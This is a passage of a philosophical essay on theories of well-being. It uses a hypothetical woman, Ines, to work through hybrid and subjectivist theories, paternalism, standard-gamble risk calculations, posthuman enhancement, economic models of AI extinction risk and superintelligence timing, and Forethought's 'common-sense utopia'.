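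Wall and Sobel deny that something must involve both worth and engagement to benefit a person. They think the pleasures of taste benefit people without having any objective worth, and that some worthwhile things benefit people who take no pleasure in them. Someone who learns the violin may gain a finer ear, greater skill and real achievements, and they think these improve her life even if she never enjoys playing.

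Wall and Sobel also ask why a hybrid theorist would insist on some engagement in every case. Suppose physics is worth 14 and Ines is half engaged with it, while crosswords are worth 4 and she adores them. The formula gives physics 7 points and crosswords 4, so the thing she cares about less is better for her. If a theorist can accept that, Wall and Sobel see no reason to deny that physics could still be better for her when she isn't engaged with it at all. One possible reason is that physics has something in it for a person who cares about it even a little, but nothing for a person who doesn't care at all. Railton's constraint was meant to settle whether this difference is important enough to justify always requiring some engagement.

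A more moderate formula might give people, for example, half of a thing's worth whatever they feel about it, and the other half in proportion to their engagement. It would put Ines at 92 if physics did not interest her at all and at 99 if she loved it. But then enough goods that bored someone could add up to a very good life. Wall and Sobel accept that enough objective goods may make up for a lack of enjoyment. But they think that enough suffering can ruin a life full of knowledge and achievement, and that no amount of pleasure can rescue a life that is pointless and debased. Their view is plausible, but if it is right, no simple sum can measure how good a life is.

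### Choosing what to care about

Shogenji tries to explain how a person's values can be bad for her without assuming that anything has objective worth. On his theory, a person's life goes well at a given time to the extent that the conditions she is aware of then match the ones she values then. The values she had when she was younger do not count, nor do those she would have if she were better informed.

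Shogenji imagines someone choosing between becoming a modestly successful musician and living in idle comfort. He values the two lives equally now. If he becomes a musician, he will be among people who encourage him and will come to value that life more, whereas idle comfort will gradually bore him. So he should become a musician. This argument relies only on predictions about what he will value in each life, and doesn't assume that music is better than idleness.

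To compare two lives, we need to decide which values to judge them by. W(*x* | *y*) is how good life *x* is for Ines, judged by the values she would have in life *y*. Suppose the treatment would give her a love of physics along with the understanding, but leave her fewer evenings for the cello. By her present values, her present life scores 85 and the treated life 80. By the values she would have after the treatment, the treated life scores 99 and her present one 60, so each life is better by the values she would have in it.

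Shogenji's solution is to judge each of Ines's possible lives by the values she would have while living it. We ignore the 80 and the 60, and compare W(present | present), which is 85, with W(treated | treated), which is 99. By this test her present values are defective, because another life open to her would match the values she would have in it better than her present life matches her present values. In his terms she would "regret" keeping her present life, even if she never felt regret, and she has reason to reshape her values. Shogenji is a subjectivist, yet on his view Ines could be perfectly content and still be missing out by a standard that rests only on her own attitudes.

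The advice assumes that we can compare 85 on one set of values with 99 on another. Shogenji acknowledges that this is often impossible. A musician may see that he would have been just as content if he had become a philosopher, but be unable to say that either life is better, because they are good in different ways. If Ines's two lives are like this, neither choice would be a mistake, and she has no shortfall.

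A harder problem is that changing one's values is often the easiest way to match them to one's life. Suppose the clinic offered Ines a pill that would make her values fit her present life perfectly. By Shogenji's test, the pill seems a better choice than the treatment, 100 to 99. Idleness also counts as a bad choice only because it becomes boring, so a pill that prevented boredom would remove the objection. And by this test, the happy man in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* should give up everyone he loves if he could be slightly better satisfied without them.

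Shogenji would accept some of this. He recommends that people come to like every part of the life they choose, and suggests that they keep their values flexible in case things don't go as they hope. He would not count the other cases as refutations, because he gives intuitions about imagined cases no role in assessing theories. Readers who do give those intuitions weight will probably conclude that he has usefully shown how to avoid choosing a life one will tire of, but not how to tell whether a life is worth being satisfied with.

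Raibley's alternative is harder to satisfy by changing what one wants, because people can't change their deepest values as easily as they can lower their standards. On his theory, a life goes well when the person succeeds, through her own activity, in realising what she values. Valuing something means identifying with it over time and letting it guide her decisions. For Ines, the treatment would be an improvement if it cured the stiffness in her hands, but perhaps not if it taught her physics. This result respects Railton's constraint. The theory's protection against satisfaction by changing one's wants is only practical, though, because a clinic that could alter deep values would remove it.

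### Why a better life is not a licence to impose it

Even if an objectivist is right that physics would be better for Ines, it does not follow that the clinic may treat her without her consent. Objectivism about welfare is a view about what benefits people, not about whether anyone may force a benefit on them. A doctor can be sure that a patient would be better off with a blood transfusion she has refused and still think it would be wrong to give it to her. Mill thought that Socrates had a better life than a satisfied fool, but he also argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is not a sufficient reason to interfere with her.

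An objectivist also has reasons to leave Ines alone. Autonomy is on many objective lists, so treating her against her will would take away one good to supply another. If the treatment would otherwise raise her from 85 to 99, but the loss of autonomy and trust lowered her score by 20 points, she would end up at 79. She would also be less likely to enjoy physics if someone forced it on her, and on the strict hybrid theory she would gain nothing from physics she did not enjoy.

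Ronald Dworkin went further and held that nobody's life can be improved against her own convictions. If that is true, forcing benefits on people is pointless as well as wrong. But opponents of paternalism don't need so strong a claim, and relying on it would be unwise, because a single exception would let critics say that the case for leaving people alone had failed.

Subjectivism gives people no special protection against interference for their own good. Someone who thinks that welfare consists in life satisfaction could put a drug in Ines's tea to raise her satisfaction from 9 to 10. Someone who accepts Railton's account could say that a fully informed Ines would want her friends to drag her to the clinic. Shogenji suggests that an AI program might one day act as an informed adviser, drawing on general knowledge and asking a person pertinent questions about herself. However good its advice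 was, whether anyone may make her take it would be a separate question.

Governments face this problem on a larger scale. *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy* warns that officials who base policy on one theory of welfare would be imposing their own view of the good life on people who reasonably disagree, and proposes using a compromise between the theories instead. The warning applies to satisfaction surveys as much as to objective lists, since a government that aimed only to raise the average satisfaction rating would also be favoring one theory.

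Children are different because someone has to make choices for them. Wall and Sobel think that if parents make a child do things she doesn't love, worthwhile things are better for her, even if she never comes to appreciate them. But this is only a claim about what benefits her. The parents' right to insist comes from their responsibility for her, and nobody has that responsibility for Ines. A friend who believes Ines is missing out can lend her a good physics book and argue with her, but Ines is free to ignore both the book and the arguments.

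## How much better another life could be, and what risk that would justify

Ines says the treated life would be "far better" than hers, but that is vague. One way to measure how much better is to ask what risk of death she would accept to get it. Suppose the treatment, instead of being safe, either works or kills her painlessly in her sleep. Health economists call this kind of choice a *standard gamble* and, like the time trade-off, use it to measure how much people value better health.

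### The break-even risk

Let death count as 0, the rest of Ines's present life as *w*, and the treated life as *b*. If the treatment has a probability *p* of killing her, its expected welfare is (1 − *p*) × *b*. Someone who wants as much expected welfare as possible accepts the treatment when this is more than *w*, so the highest risk she accepts is

*p* = 1 − *w*/*b*

If Ines is at 85 and would be at 99 with treatment, the greatest risk she should accept is 1 − 85/99, or about 14 per cent. This is also the share of her remaining life she should be willing to give up in a time trade-off. If we instead use her satisfaction ratings, and treatment would take her from 9 to 10, the top of the scale, she should accept a risk of up to 1 − 9/10, or 10 per cent. If the treated life would be twice as good, the limit is 50 per cent, and if it would be ten times as good, 90 per cent.

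The risk worth accepting depends on where the welfare scale has its zero, but not on whether the scale runs to 10 or 100. A 0 on the satisfaction survey doesn't mean "no better than being dead". Suppose Ines thinks that a life she rated 5 would be no better for her than being dead. Her present life is then worth 4 points and the treated life 5, so she should accept a risk of up to 20 per cent. The survey has no question about which rating she would give a life no better than being dead, so we can't work out from her rating alone how much risk she should accept.

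### What a refusal would show

Suppose Ines says that the treated life would be ten times as good as hers, and the treatment has a 50 per cent chance of killing her. The formula implies that she should accept, because the gamble has five times the expected welfare of staying as she is, but she refuses, as most of us would.

She may not fully believe the clinic. Suppose she thinks that, if she survives, her life has a chance *q* of becoming ten times as good and will otherwise stay the same. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × (1 + 9*q*) times as much as her present life, so it is worth more than her present life only if *q* is above one in nine. Someone who distrusts medical advertising might well put *q* lower than that.

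Ines may also be cautious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that doubled their remaining lifespan on heads and killed them on tails, even with a $10,000 reward or an extra year for heads. Economists often explain this by supposing that additional years, or better ones, add less and less value. Bostrom uses a typical estimate from health economics, on which twice as much good life is worth only about 1.67 times as much. On that estimate, she should accept a risk of up to 40 per cent, rather than 50, for a life twice as good, but still up to 82 per cent for a life ten times as good.

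Lara Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* (2013) that a rational person can be even more cautious, giving extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble. In one version of her theory, she squares the probability of the good outcome, which makes a 50 per cent chance of success count as 25 per cent. The gamble is still worth two and a half times Ines's present life, so moderate caution doesn't explain Ines's refusal.

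Ines may care about things other than her own welfare. If she dies, her friends will grieve and her students will lose their cello teacher. These are good reasons to refuse the treatment, but they don't settle how much better the treated life would be for her.

Finally, she may deny that prudence requires her to maximise anything. Slote's idea that people may settle for what is good enough seemed weak when the treatment was safe, because Ines had nothing to lose. It is more attractive when the treatment is risky, because a person with a good life can reasonably want to make sure she keeps it, and someone at 85 has more to keep than someone at 30.

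Some decision theorists would object that "ten times as good" has no meaning apart from such choices. On their view, welfare numbers only represent which gambles a person would accept if she were informed and consistent. Ines's refusal would then show that the treated life is less than twice as good by her own standards, whatever she says. This makes the formula true by definition, but it also means the formula no longer gives her a reason to accept the gamble. To use it as advice, we need another way to find out how much better one life is than another.

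### Whether welfare has a ceiling

On some theories there is a limit to how good a life can be. The life satisfaction scale stops at 10, and on Gloor's tranquilism no moment can be better than one without cravings. If the limit is 100 and Ines is at 85, no treatment could justify a risk of death above 15 per cent, however impressive the clinic becomes. A man at 30 could accept up to 70 per cent. (A ceiling on one person's welfare would not by itself limit the value of a future containing many people.)

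Hedonism sets no obvious limit on how good a life could be, since pleasures might become more intense or last longer. On an objective list theory, whether there is a limit depends on whether there is always more to understand or achieve, and on whether each addition improves the life as much as earlier ones did.

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, argues that human lives are nowhere near any limit. He defines a *posthuman* as a being with at least one general capacity (staying healthy, thinking or feeling) far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He describes a transformation that begins modestly, as your knee stops hurting, you follow difficult arguments more easily, and you take up the saxophone instead of watching television for four hours a day. By your 170th birthday you have invented new art forms, and you listen to music that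 is to Mozart as Mozart is to bad background music.

One of his arguments is that people who already have a capacity to a high degree still want more of it. He thinks that gifted musicians are at least as keen to improve as people with no ear for music, and that this would be true even in solitary confinement, where nobody could reward them. Another hundred dollars means much less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but more musical ability does not seem to lose its value in that way. It would be odd if the gains stopped exactly at the level of the most talented living person.

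Bostrom offers this partly as a personal impression. He notes that people may have become good musicians because they cared unusually strongly about music to begin with, in which case their keenness is weak evidence of what others would gain. The argument also concerns only whether further improvement would be worth having, not how large the total gain could be. Gains can continue forever and still approach a limit, as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... never goes above 1.

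Bostrom also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged between 80 and 98. About 41 per cent would not give up any time for excellent health, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve. He uses this to show that very old people, who know what their lives are like, usually want to go on living. But someone who would give up at most one month in twelve treats her present life as worth at least 92 per cent of a healthy one. If these patients are good judges, excellent health would not make their lives several times better. Or they may just have been unwilling to give up any of the time they had left.

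Bostrom's most ambitious argument is that the lives open to posthumans probably include some much better than ours, because their range of possible lives is much larger. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and reports plains, lakes, forests and a sea. Even before anyone visits them, it is reasonable to expect great riches somewhere out there. We may be like children who cannot see why adults make such a fuss about romantic love.

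The argument makes it likely that better lives are possible, but gives little indication of how much better they would be. Suppose the quality of possible lives follows a bell curve. The best of a thousand lives picked at random will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Searching a thousand times as many lives therefore increases the best one's distance above the average by only about half. If quality instead has a long tail, with a few lives far above the rest, a wider search could find a life many times better.

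### What people say about their best experiences

One test of which picture is right looked at single experiences. In 2019 the Qualia Research Institute, a group that studies consciousness, published a small online survey by Andrés Gómez-Emilsson. He asked people to name their most pleasant and most painful experiences and to say how many times more intense the top one was than the next. He concluded that the answers fitted a long tail better than a bell curve, and that a person's best experience might therefore be several times as good as another she would also call wonderful.

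Suppose Ines is awake for 112 hours a week and each hour is worth 1. If the treatment replaced one of those hours with an hour worth 100, her week would be worth 211, nearly double. Hedonism would then imply that she should accept a 47 per cent risk of death to get the treatment, even if it changed nothing else in her life.

The survey can't support a figure like that. People had to remember experiences that might be decades old, and they had to answer with a ratio even if they had never thought of pleasure in that way. Someone who says that her wedding was "ten times better" than her graduation may mean only that it was much better. Asking whether she would swap ten graduations for one wedding might not settle this, because she might enjoy the later graduations less than the first. Even if the ratios are accurate, they compare intensity, which is only part of what makes a life good on most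 theories.

### Lives scaled to human beings

Nicholas Agar accepts some enhancement but doubts that we should want as much as Bostrom does. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he defends moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to the present human range. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he strongly criticises every form of radical enhancement, which would take abilities far beyond that range. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) describes his position as a middle ground between opposing all enhancement and welcoming all of it.

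The disagreement is about how to measure an improvement. On what Agar calls the *objective* ideal, the more an enhancement increases a capacity, the more valuable it is. On the *anthropocentric* ideal, its value also depends on how it relates to human experience, so a larger increase can be worth less. For example, any phone can now play chess better than the world champion, yet people still follow championship matches between humans, partly because they can imagine themselves finding the moves. If a treatment let Ines play the cello in ways no human listener could follow, she would be a better cellist by the objective measure, but it is less clear whether she would have more of what she now loves about playing.

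Agar is probably right that much of what we value is scaled to us, but that scale could change along with the person. A posthuman Ines would have posthuman listeners, and might enjoy their company as much as she enjoys her friends' now. Bostrom would say that the villagers also love their valley, and that their love for it is no reason to think nothing better lies beyond it. Agar's argument shows that the posthuman life would not be better *for her* only if her present perspective should carry some weight in judging a life in which she will no longer have it.

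Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers the related worry that people might have nothing worthwhile left to do once technology could do everything for them. He answers that a good life could still contain pleasure, rich experiences, activities worth doing for their own sake, challenges that people set themselves as they do in games, and ties to other people and to tradition. Those who think achievement requires real need would call this a poorer life than it sounds, because nothing depends on whether you succeed in a game.

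### Whether the person who benefits would still be Ines

A treatment might make somebody much better off without making Ines better off. Bostrom considers Joe Bloggs, who admits that Haydn's life is better than his own. If a machine gradually replaced Bloggs's memories, goals and personality with Haydn's, Bloggs would arguably cease to exist, and it is hard to see what he would gain.

Bostrom thinks that becoming posthuman could be different, because people could keep their memories, projects and relationships while adding new abilities. It would help if the change were gradual, the person chose each step, and she could still use her old abilities. He compares it with growing up, which we don't think is a disaster for the child, even though an adult's abilities are very different from a baby's.

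The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because Ines has projects and friendships to leave behind and a baby has none. *Weak transhumanism* discusses Agar's worry that a radically enhanced person would find her earlier experiences and achievements boring and irrelevant, which would split her life in two. If Ines came to find her old friends' conversation as dull as most adults find a toddler's, she would have lost something she now cares about, even if she were still the same person.

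Some philosophers, including Jeff McMahan, think that how much a person has reason to care about her own future depends on how closely it connects with her present mind. We can add this to the formula by multiplying *b* by the strength of the connection. Suppose the treated life would be ten times as good, but Ines has only a fifth as much reason to care about the person living it as about herself untreated. The treated life then counts as twice as good, and the risk she should accept falls from 90 to 50 per cent. If she had only a tenth as much reason, she should accept no risk.

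### Being well off and being fortunate

McMahan also distinguishes how well off someone is from how fortunate she is. In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) he points out that a contented dog probably has much lower welfare than most people, but we don't pity it for being a dog. Its welfare may be as high as we could expect given its capacities, so it isn't unfortunate. Fortune therefore depends on a comparison, but comparing an animal with others of its species can give the wrong answer. McMahan imagines a chimpanzee that becomes as intelligent as a ten-year-old child through gene therapy and then loses this ability through brain damage. It is now an ordinary chimpanzee, yet it has plainly suffered a misfortune. He concludes, roughly, that fortune depends on the welfare that an individual's own psychological capacities make possible.

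On that view, Ines is very fortunate. Her 85 is excellent if her present capacities allow at most 100, and the existence of posthumans at 1,000 would not make her unlucky, any more than our existence makes dogs unlucky. Bostrom adds, however, that if people normally grew into posthumans, we would think it a misfortune when someone did not. Ines would be no worse off in such a society, but she might count as much less fortunate.

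This helps explain how she can be so satisfied despite her belief about the treatment. Her rating of 9 may reflect how fortunate she thinks she is, while her belief is about how well off she could be. The break-even formula uses only welfare, so a person can have a strong reason to gamble even if she has no reason to feel sorry for herself.

### Gambling with everyone's lives

Some economists and philosophers have applied similar reasoning to artificial intelligence, which might make people much better off but might also kill them. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction faster economic growth is worth. In his first model, using advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10 per cent a year, and each year of use has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, a figure he made up to illustrate the trade-off.

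Jones measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about 6 years' consumption. Running the AI for another year gains 10 per cent of a year's consumption and loses 1 per cent of the value of life, or 6 per cent of a year's consumption, so society should continue. But as people get richer, each extra dollar matters less to them and life becomes more valuable compared with consumption. Society should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years' consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

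How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists call the *curvature* of utility and write as γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, without limit. Society should run the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the welfare from a year of life is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption compared with today's average, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 per cent richer and has run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, the expected loss of welfare is 0.12 from the start, which is more than the gain, and society should not use the AI at all for either value of γ.

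In a second model, society takes a single risk of extinction at the start and then gets either growth of 10 per cent a year or, in the most extreme case, infinite consumption immediately. Jones also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, raising average lifespan from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
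|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

We can check one of these figures with the formula used for Ines. When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the welfare of a year from 6 to 7, so the acceptable risk is 1 − 6/7, or about 14 per cent. This is almost exactly the risk Ines should accept to go from 85 to 99. Jones's figure is half that because he assumes that consumption would grow by 2 per cent a year even without AI, so people would gradually approach the ceiling anyway. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, also finds that allowing for growth without AI weakens the case for accepting high risks.

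Longer lives make such a difference because this ceiling applies to extra consumption but not to extra years. A second century of life can be as good as the first, while a second million dollars adds much less than the first million.

Jones's ceiling is a limit on what people can get from consumption with their present tastes and abilities, and it doesn't show that welfare itself has a limit. If Bostrom is right about posthuman lives, AI could change what people are able to enjoy, and a year of life might be worth up to 70 instead of 7. The acceptable risk would then be far higher, even if γ is 2. So the model's cautious results depend on the assumption that people's tastes and abilities won't change in this way, which the philosophical arguments leave open.

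### When to launch superintelligence

Bostrom's paper on the timing of *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than humans, explicitly includes the quality of later life in its calculation. He considers only the interests of people already alive, and compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 per cent (1 − 40/1,400).

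With so many extra years, the quality of later life hardly affects the limit, which would rise only to 99.7 per cent if later life were ten times as good as life now. But if superintelligence added just 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent for life of the same quality, 67 per cent if it were twice as good and 93 per cent if it were ten times as good.

Quality also matters much more if people care less about the distant future. Bostrom's middle assumption is that each year counts for about 3 per cent less than the one before, so the 40 years count as about 18 and the 1,400 as only about 33. The limit falls to 44 per cent if later life is no better than life now, but is 72 per cent if it is twice as good and 94 per cent if it is ten times as good.

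People could also wait while researchers make the technology safer. The table shows the optimal waiting times in Bostrom's model, with the same 3 per cent discount.

| Risk if launched today | Yearly reduction in that risk | Later life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.6 years | Launch now | Launch now |
| 50% | None | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
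| 50% | 1% | 29.1 years | Launch now | Launch now |
| 50% | 10% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 4.1 years |
| 80% | 1% | 75.8 years | 27.1 years | 2.6 months |
| 80% | 50% | 4.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.5 years |

When safety improves slowly, the assumed quality of later life can change the recommendation from waiting decades, or never launching, to launching immediately. The same assumption changes the wait by only about a year when safety improves quickly.

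Even an infinitely good future would not always justify launching at once, because a better future also makes failure a greater loss. Suppose researchers reduce the risk by 10 per cent a year. A year's delay by itself reduces the expected benefit by about 5.5 per cent, because 2.5 per cent of people die and the rest value the benefit 3 per cent less. But waiting also makes success more likely. By Bostrom's formula, waiting is better whenever the risk is above about 34 per cent, however good the later life would be.

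Bostrom doesn't treat these results as policy. He sets aside future generations, whose interests could favour much more caution, and suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is possible and then perhaps pausing briefly before full deployment. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to stake everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and we might not be here if they had. Another reader objects that the calculation leaves out things people want, such as happy lives for their children. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours speed, and that he is examining one part of a more complicated ethical view.

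The comparison with surgery also overlooks that a patient risks only her own life, while a launch would risk everybody's, and people have different amounts to lose. Bostrom acknowledges that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable. If a launch would raise every survivor's welfare to 100 and we ignore the length of their lives, Ines should accept a risk of up to 15 per cent, while a man whose welfare is 30 should accept up to 70. At a risk of 40 per cent, the launch would be a good bet for him and a very bad one for her, but neither could take or refuse it alone.

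## What each theory of welfare says about a comfortable future made by AI

Bostrom's launch dates depend on how good life would be for the people who survived. Suppose the launch killed nobody, people stayed in control, and AI systems produced more food, medicine and housing than anyone could use. Would the people living then be about as well off as people can be?

In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice, MacAskill said that on the common-sense view, a future is close to the best possible once people have got rid of poverty, illness and dictatorship and are free to live as they like. He thinks this view is mistaken.

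### Common-sense utopia

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future that holders of this view might hope for, which they call *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and join a wide range of groups and cultures. Science advances without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

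*Easygoing liberalism* is the view that a comfortable future made by AI would be at least mostly great. Easygoing liberals care that people get to live the lives they want, whatever those lives are, so they think abundance and freedom are more or less enough. Some people would disagree, such as a religious conservative who expects wealth and technology to destroy the ways of life that matter most.

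Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by gambles, much as the break-even formula does for Ines. Extinction counts as 0, and the best feasible future, which is about the best in ten thousand of the ways things might go, counts as 1. A future is worth 0.5 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a coin flip between the two, and it is "mostly great" if it is worth more than that. Easygoing liberals therefore have to say that a guarantee of common-sense utopia is better than the coin flip.

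*How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a LessWrong summary of Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, describes a choice between common-sense utopia for certain and a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise. Their intuitions strongly favour the certain option, but they conclude that those intuitions are mistaken, which means that common-sense utopia is worth less than a tenth of the best feasible future.

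This doesn't mean that anyone should take the gamble. A person can think a gamble more valuable than a certainty and still think it very wrong to take such a risk with other people's lives, a point made in the notes to Forethought's essay. It also doesn't mean that common-sense utopia would be a disappointing place to live. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (April 2026), Moorhouse warns that talk of tiny fractions can make a future sound barren when its joy and freedom would be real and might far exceed everything people have enjoyed so far.

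### What the inhabitants might not notice

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with practices such as slavery, cruel punishment or the subjection of women. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that these wrongs were often not obvious at the time, even to the victims. A comfortable future might have faults that are just as hard to see. Its laws might forbid the most valuable things available because they seem unnatural or a threat to public order, as most countries now forbid most recreational drugs. Its leaders might adopt a mistaken theory of welfare and organise everything around it.

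The notes to Forethought's essay include a case close to Ines's. Someone has severe chronic pain but is otherwise satisfied with her career, relationships and sense of purpose. Doctors develop a fast and effective cure. She can reasonably think that her life is not going very well now, that her ideal life would be much better, and that a nearly ideal life is within easy reach. She knows what is wrong because she feels pain, but people in common-sense utopia might have no comparable sign that something is wrong.

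Suppose Ines lived in such a future, and the government had banned her treatment a century before she was born. She would rate her life 9 and never hear of the clinic. She would be more like Marta, whose satisfaction is no evidence of whether a better life is possible, although Ines would be free in nearly every other way. If people had also engineered their wants to suit their circumstances, she might not be interested in the treatment even if she learned about it.

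### Three futures and five theories

Whether the inhabitants of common-sense utopia are missing much depends on what welfare is. We can compare their future with two others that Moorhouse and MacAskill mention. In one, the inhabitants are "happiness machines", digital beings in constant bliss that know nothing, have no friends and never develop. In the other, people strive and accomplish a great deal, understand the world deeply and love their friends, but feel only modest pleasure. We assume that each future has the same number of inhabitants and that they live equally long, so the futures differ only in how well each life goes.

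| Theory | Common-sense utopia | Blissful machines | Striving lives, modest pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Very good | Best | Good, but the worst of the three |
| Desire theory | Very good | Anything from nothing to complete success, depending on what they want | Good if most of their ambitions succeed |
| Life satisfaction theory | Very good | Nothing, unless they can judge their lives | Depends on their standards |
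| Objective list theory | Good to excellent, depending on how people use their freedom | Poor: one good out of several | Excellent, perhaps the best |
| Hybrid theory | Good if people enjoy worthwhile things | Little or nothing | Excellent if they are absorbed in what they do |

Hedonists can clearly rank these futures, because bliss feels better than wonderful happiness, which feels better than modest pleasure. It is less clear how much better each one is than the next. If the machines' bliss is only slightly better than the happiness of people in common-sense utopia, hedonists can agree with easygoing liberals that the comfortable future is close to the best.

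Desire theorists should think well of common-sense utopia, since abundance and freedom let people get most of what they want for themselves. But abundance can't make a particular person love you or let everyone win the same race. The strivers have succeeded at a great deal, though they probably wanted more than they achieved. On this theory, a machine that wants nothing gets no welfare from its bliss. If it wants only for its bliss to continue, it gets everything it wants, but how much welfare that gives it depends on how we add up desires, as it did for Mira.

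On the life satisfaction theory, the machines have no welfare if, like Plant's dog, they have no view of how their lives are going. If their designers made them able to judge their lives and ensured that they judged them favourably, they would all score 10 out of 10. Sumner would ask whether a standard installed by a designer was really the machine's own. People in common-sense utopia would presumably rate their lives highly, because they are happy and have chosen how to live. The strivers might too, like Plant's struggling artist, but those with very high standards might give their lives a 6.

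The description of common-sense utopia leaves out much of what an objective list theorist needs to know. Scientific understanding advances, but AI systems might do all the science while nobody else understands any of it. People can join many groups, but they might prefer to be entertained at home. If most of them use their freedom to learn, make things and look after their friends, their lives are excellent, because they have these goods as well as happiness. The strivers have every good on the list and lack only some of the pleasure, whereas the machines have only pleasure.

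Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that an objective list theorist might think a future of happiness machines had lost almost everything of value. That follows only if pleasure has a small weight on the list or if a life needs several goods at once to be good. A theorist who gave pleasure half the weight and added up the goods would say the machines had about half the welfare they could have.

The hybrid theory assigns the machines less welfare, because their bliss is not a response to anything worthwhile. On the simple formula that multiplies worth by engagement, their welfare is 0. Wall and Sobel would count this bliss as somewhat good for them, as they do the pleasures of taste. The strivers do well if "modest pleasure" is compatible with complete absorption, as it can be for someone writing a difficult book. On a theory like Kagan's, though, their modest pleasure would limit how well off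 they are.

Common-sense utopia is not the worst of the three on any theory, and easygoing liberals can fairly count that as an advantage. But it could still be far from the best on the theory that is true.

### Why the theories agree today

For now, the theories give much the same practical advice. Curing a child's malaria, for example, improves her life on all of them.

The notes to Forethought's essay explain why this agreement is unsurprising. Philosophers take a theory of welfare seriously only if it fits most people's judgements about familiar cases. Those judgements are fairly uniform, because similar evolutionary pressures shaped them, so the theories that survive agree about those cases. The notes compare this to drawing curves through a fixed set of points. For example, the formulas *x* and *x* + *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) give the same answers when *x* is 0, 1, 2 or 3, but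 when *x* is 10, the first gives 10 and the second gives 5,050. Someone who checked only those first four values would think it made no difference which formula was right.

Human lives stay within a familiar range because our minds link the elements of welfare. We tend to enjoy our friends, want what we enjoy, and think well of our lives when we get it. A designer could remove any of these links, building a mind that felt bliss alone in the dark or one that pursued mathematics passionately and felt nothing. If the designer relied on the wrong theory of welfare, such a mind could have almost none of the welfare the designer intended.

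In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill suggests that we may already be making this kind of mistake about knowledge and achievement. His best guess is that only happy experiences are good in themselves. Any civilisation needs knowledge to survive, and beings that need something often come to value it for its own sake, so many philosophers may list knowledge as a basic good only because it is useful. An objectivist can reply that pleasure is useful too, since it rewards animals for eating and mating, yet we don't conclude that pleasure is worthless. If usefulness undermines the case for knowledge as a basic good, it also undermines the case for pleasure, unless we have some more direct way of knowing that pleasure is good.

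### Multiplying and adding

The table compares lives, but futures also differ in things like how varied their inhabitants are and how they treat digital beings. Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that a future's value is the product of several factors rather than the sum, to explain how one fault could remove most of that value. On this model, a world of happy, free people who are all copies of one another might be far from ideal, and so might a world of happy and very varied drones with no freedom.

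In their simplest model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Because the factors are independent and each averages 0.5, the expected value of the product of *N* factors is 0.5ᴺ, or about 0.03 for five factors. The table compares multiplying five such factors with averaging them.

| | Multiplying | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the future | 0.03 | 0.50 |
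| Value that a quarter of futures exceed | 0.034 | 0.59 |
| Value that one future in a thousand exceeds | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Share of futures worth more than half of that | 1.5% | 69% |

If we treat the one-in-a-thousand future as the best feasible one, only about one future in 65 is mostly great when we multiply the factors, but more than two-thirds are when we average the same factors. So this argument that a mostly-great future is hard to reach depends almost entirely on multiplying them.

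The notes to Forethought's essay give an example with six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. Changing the 0.03 to 0.9 would raise the average to 0.93 and the product to 0.64, about thirty times as high. Several small faults can also lower the product a lot, since five factors of 0.8 multiply to 0.33.

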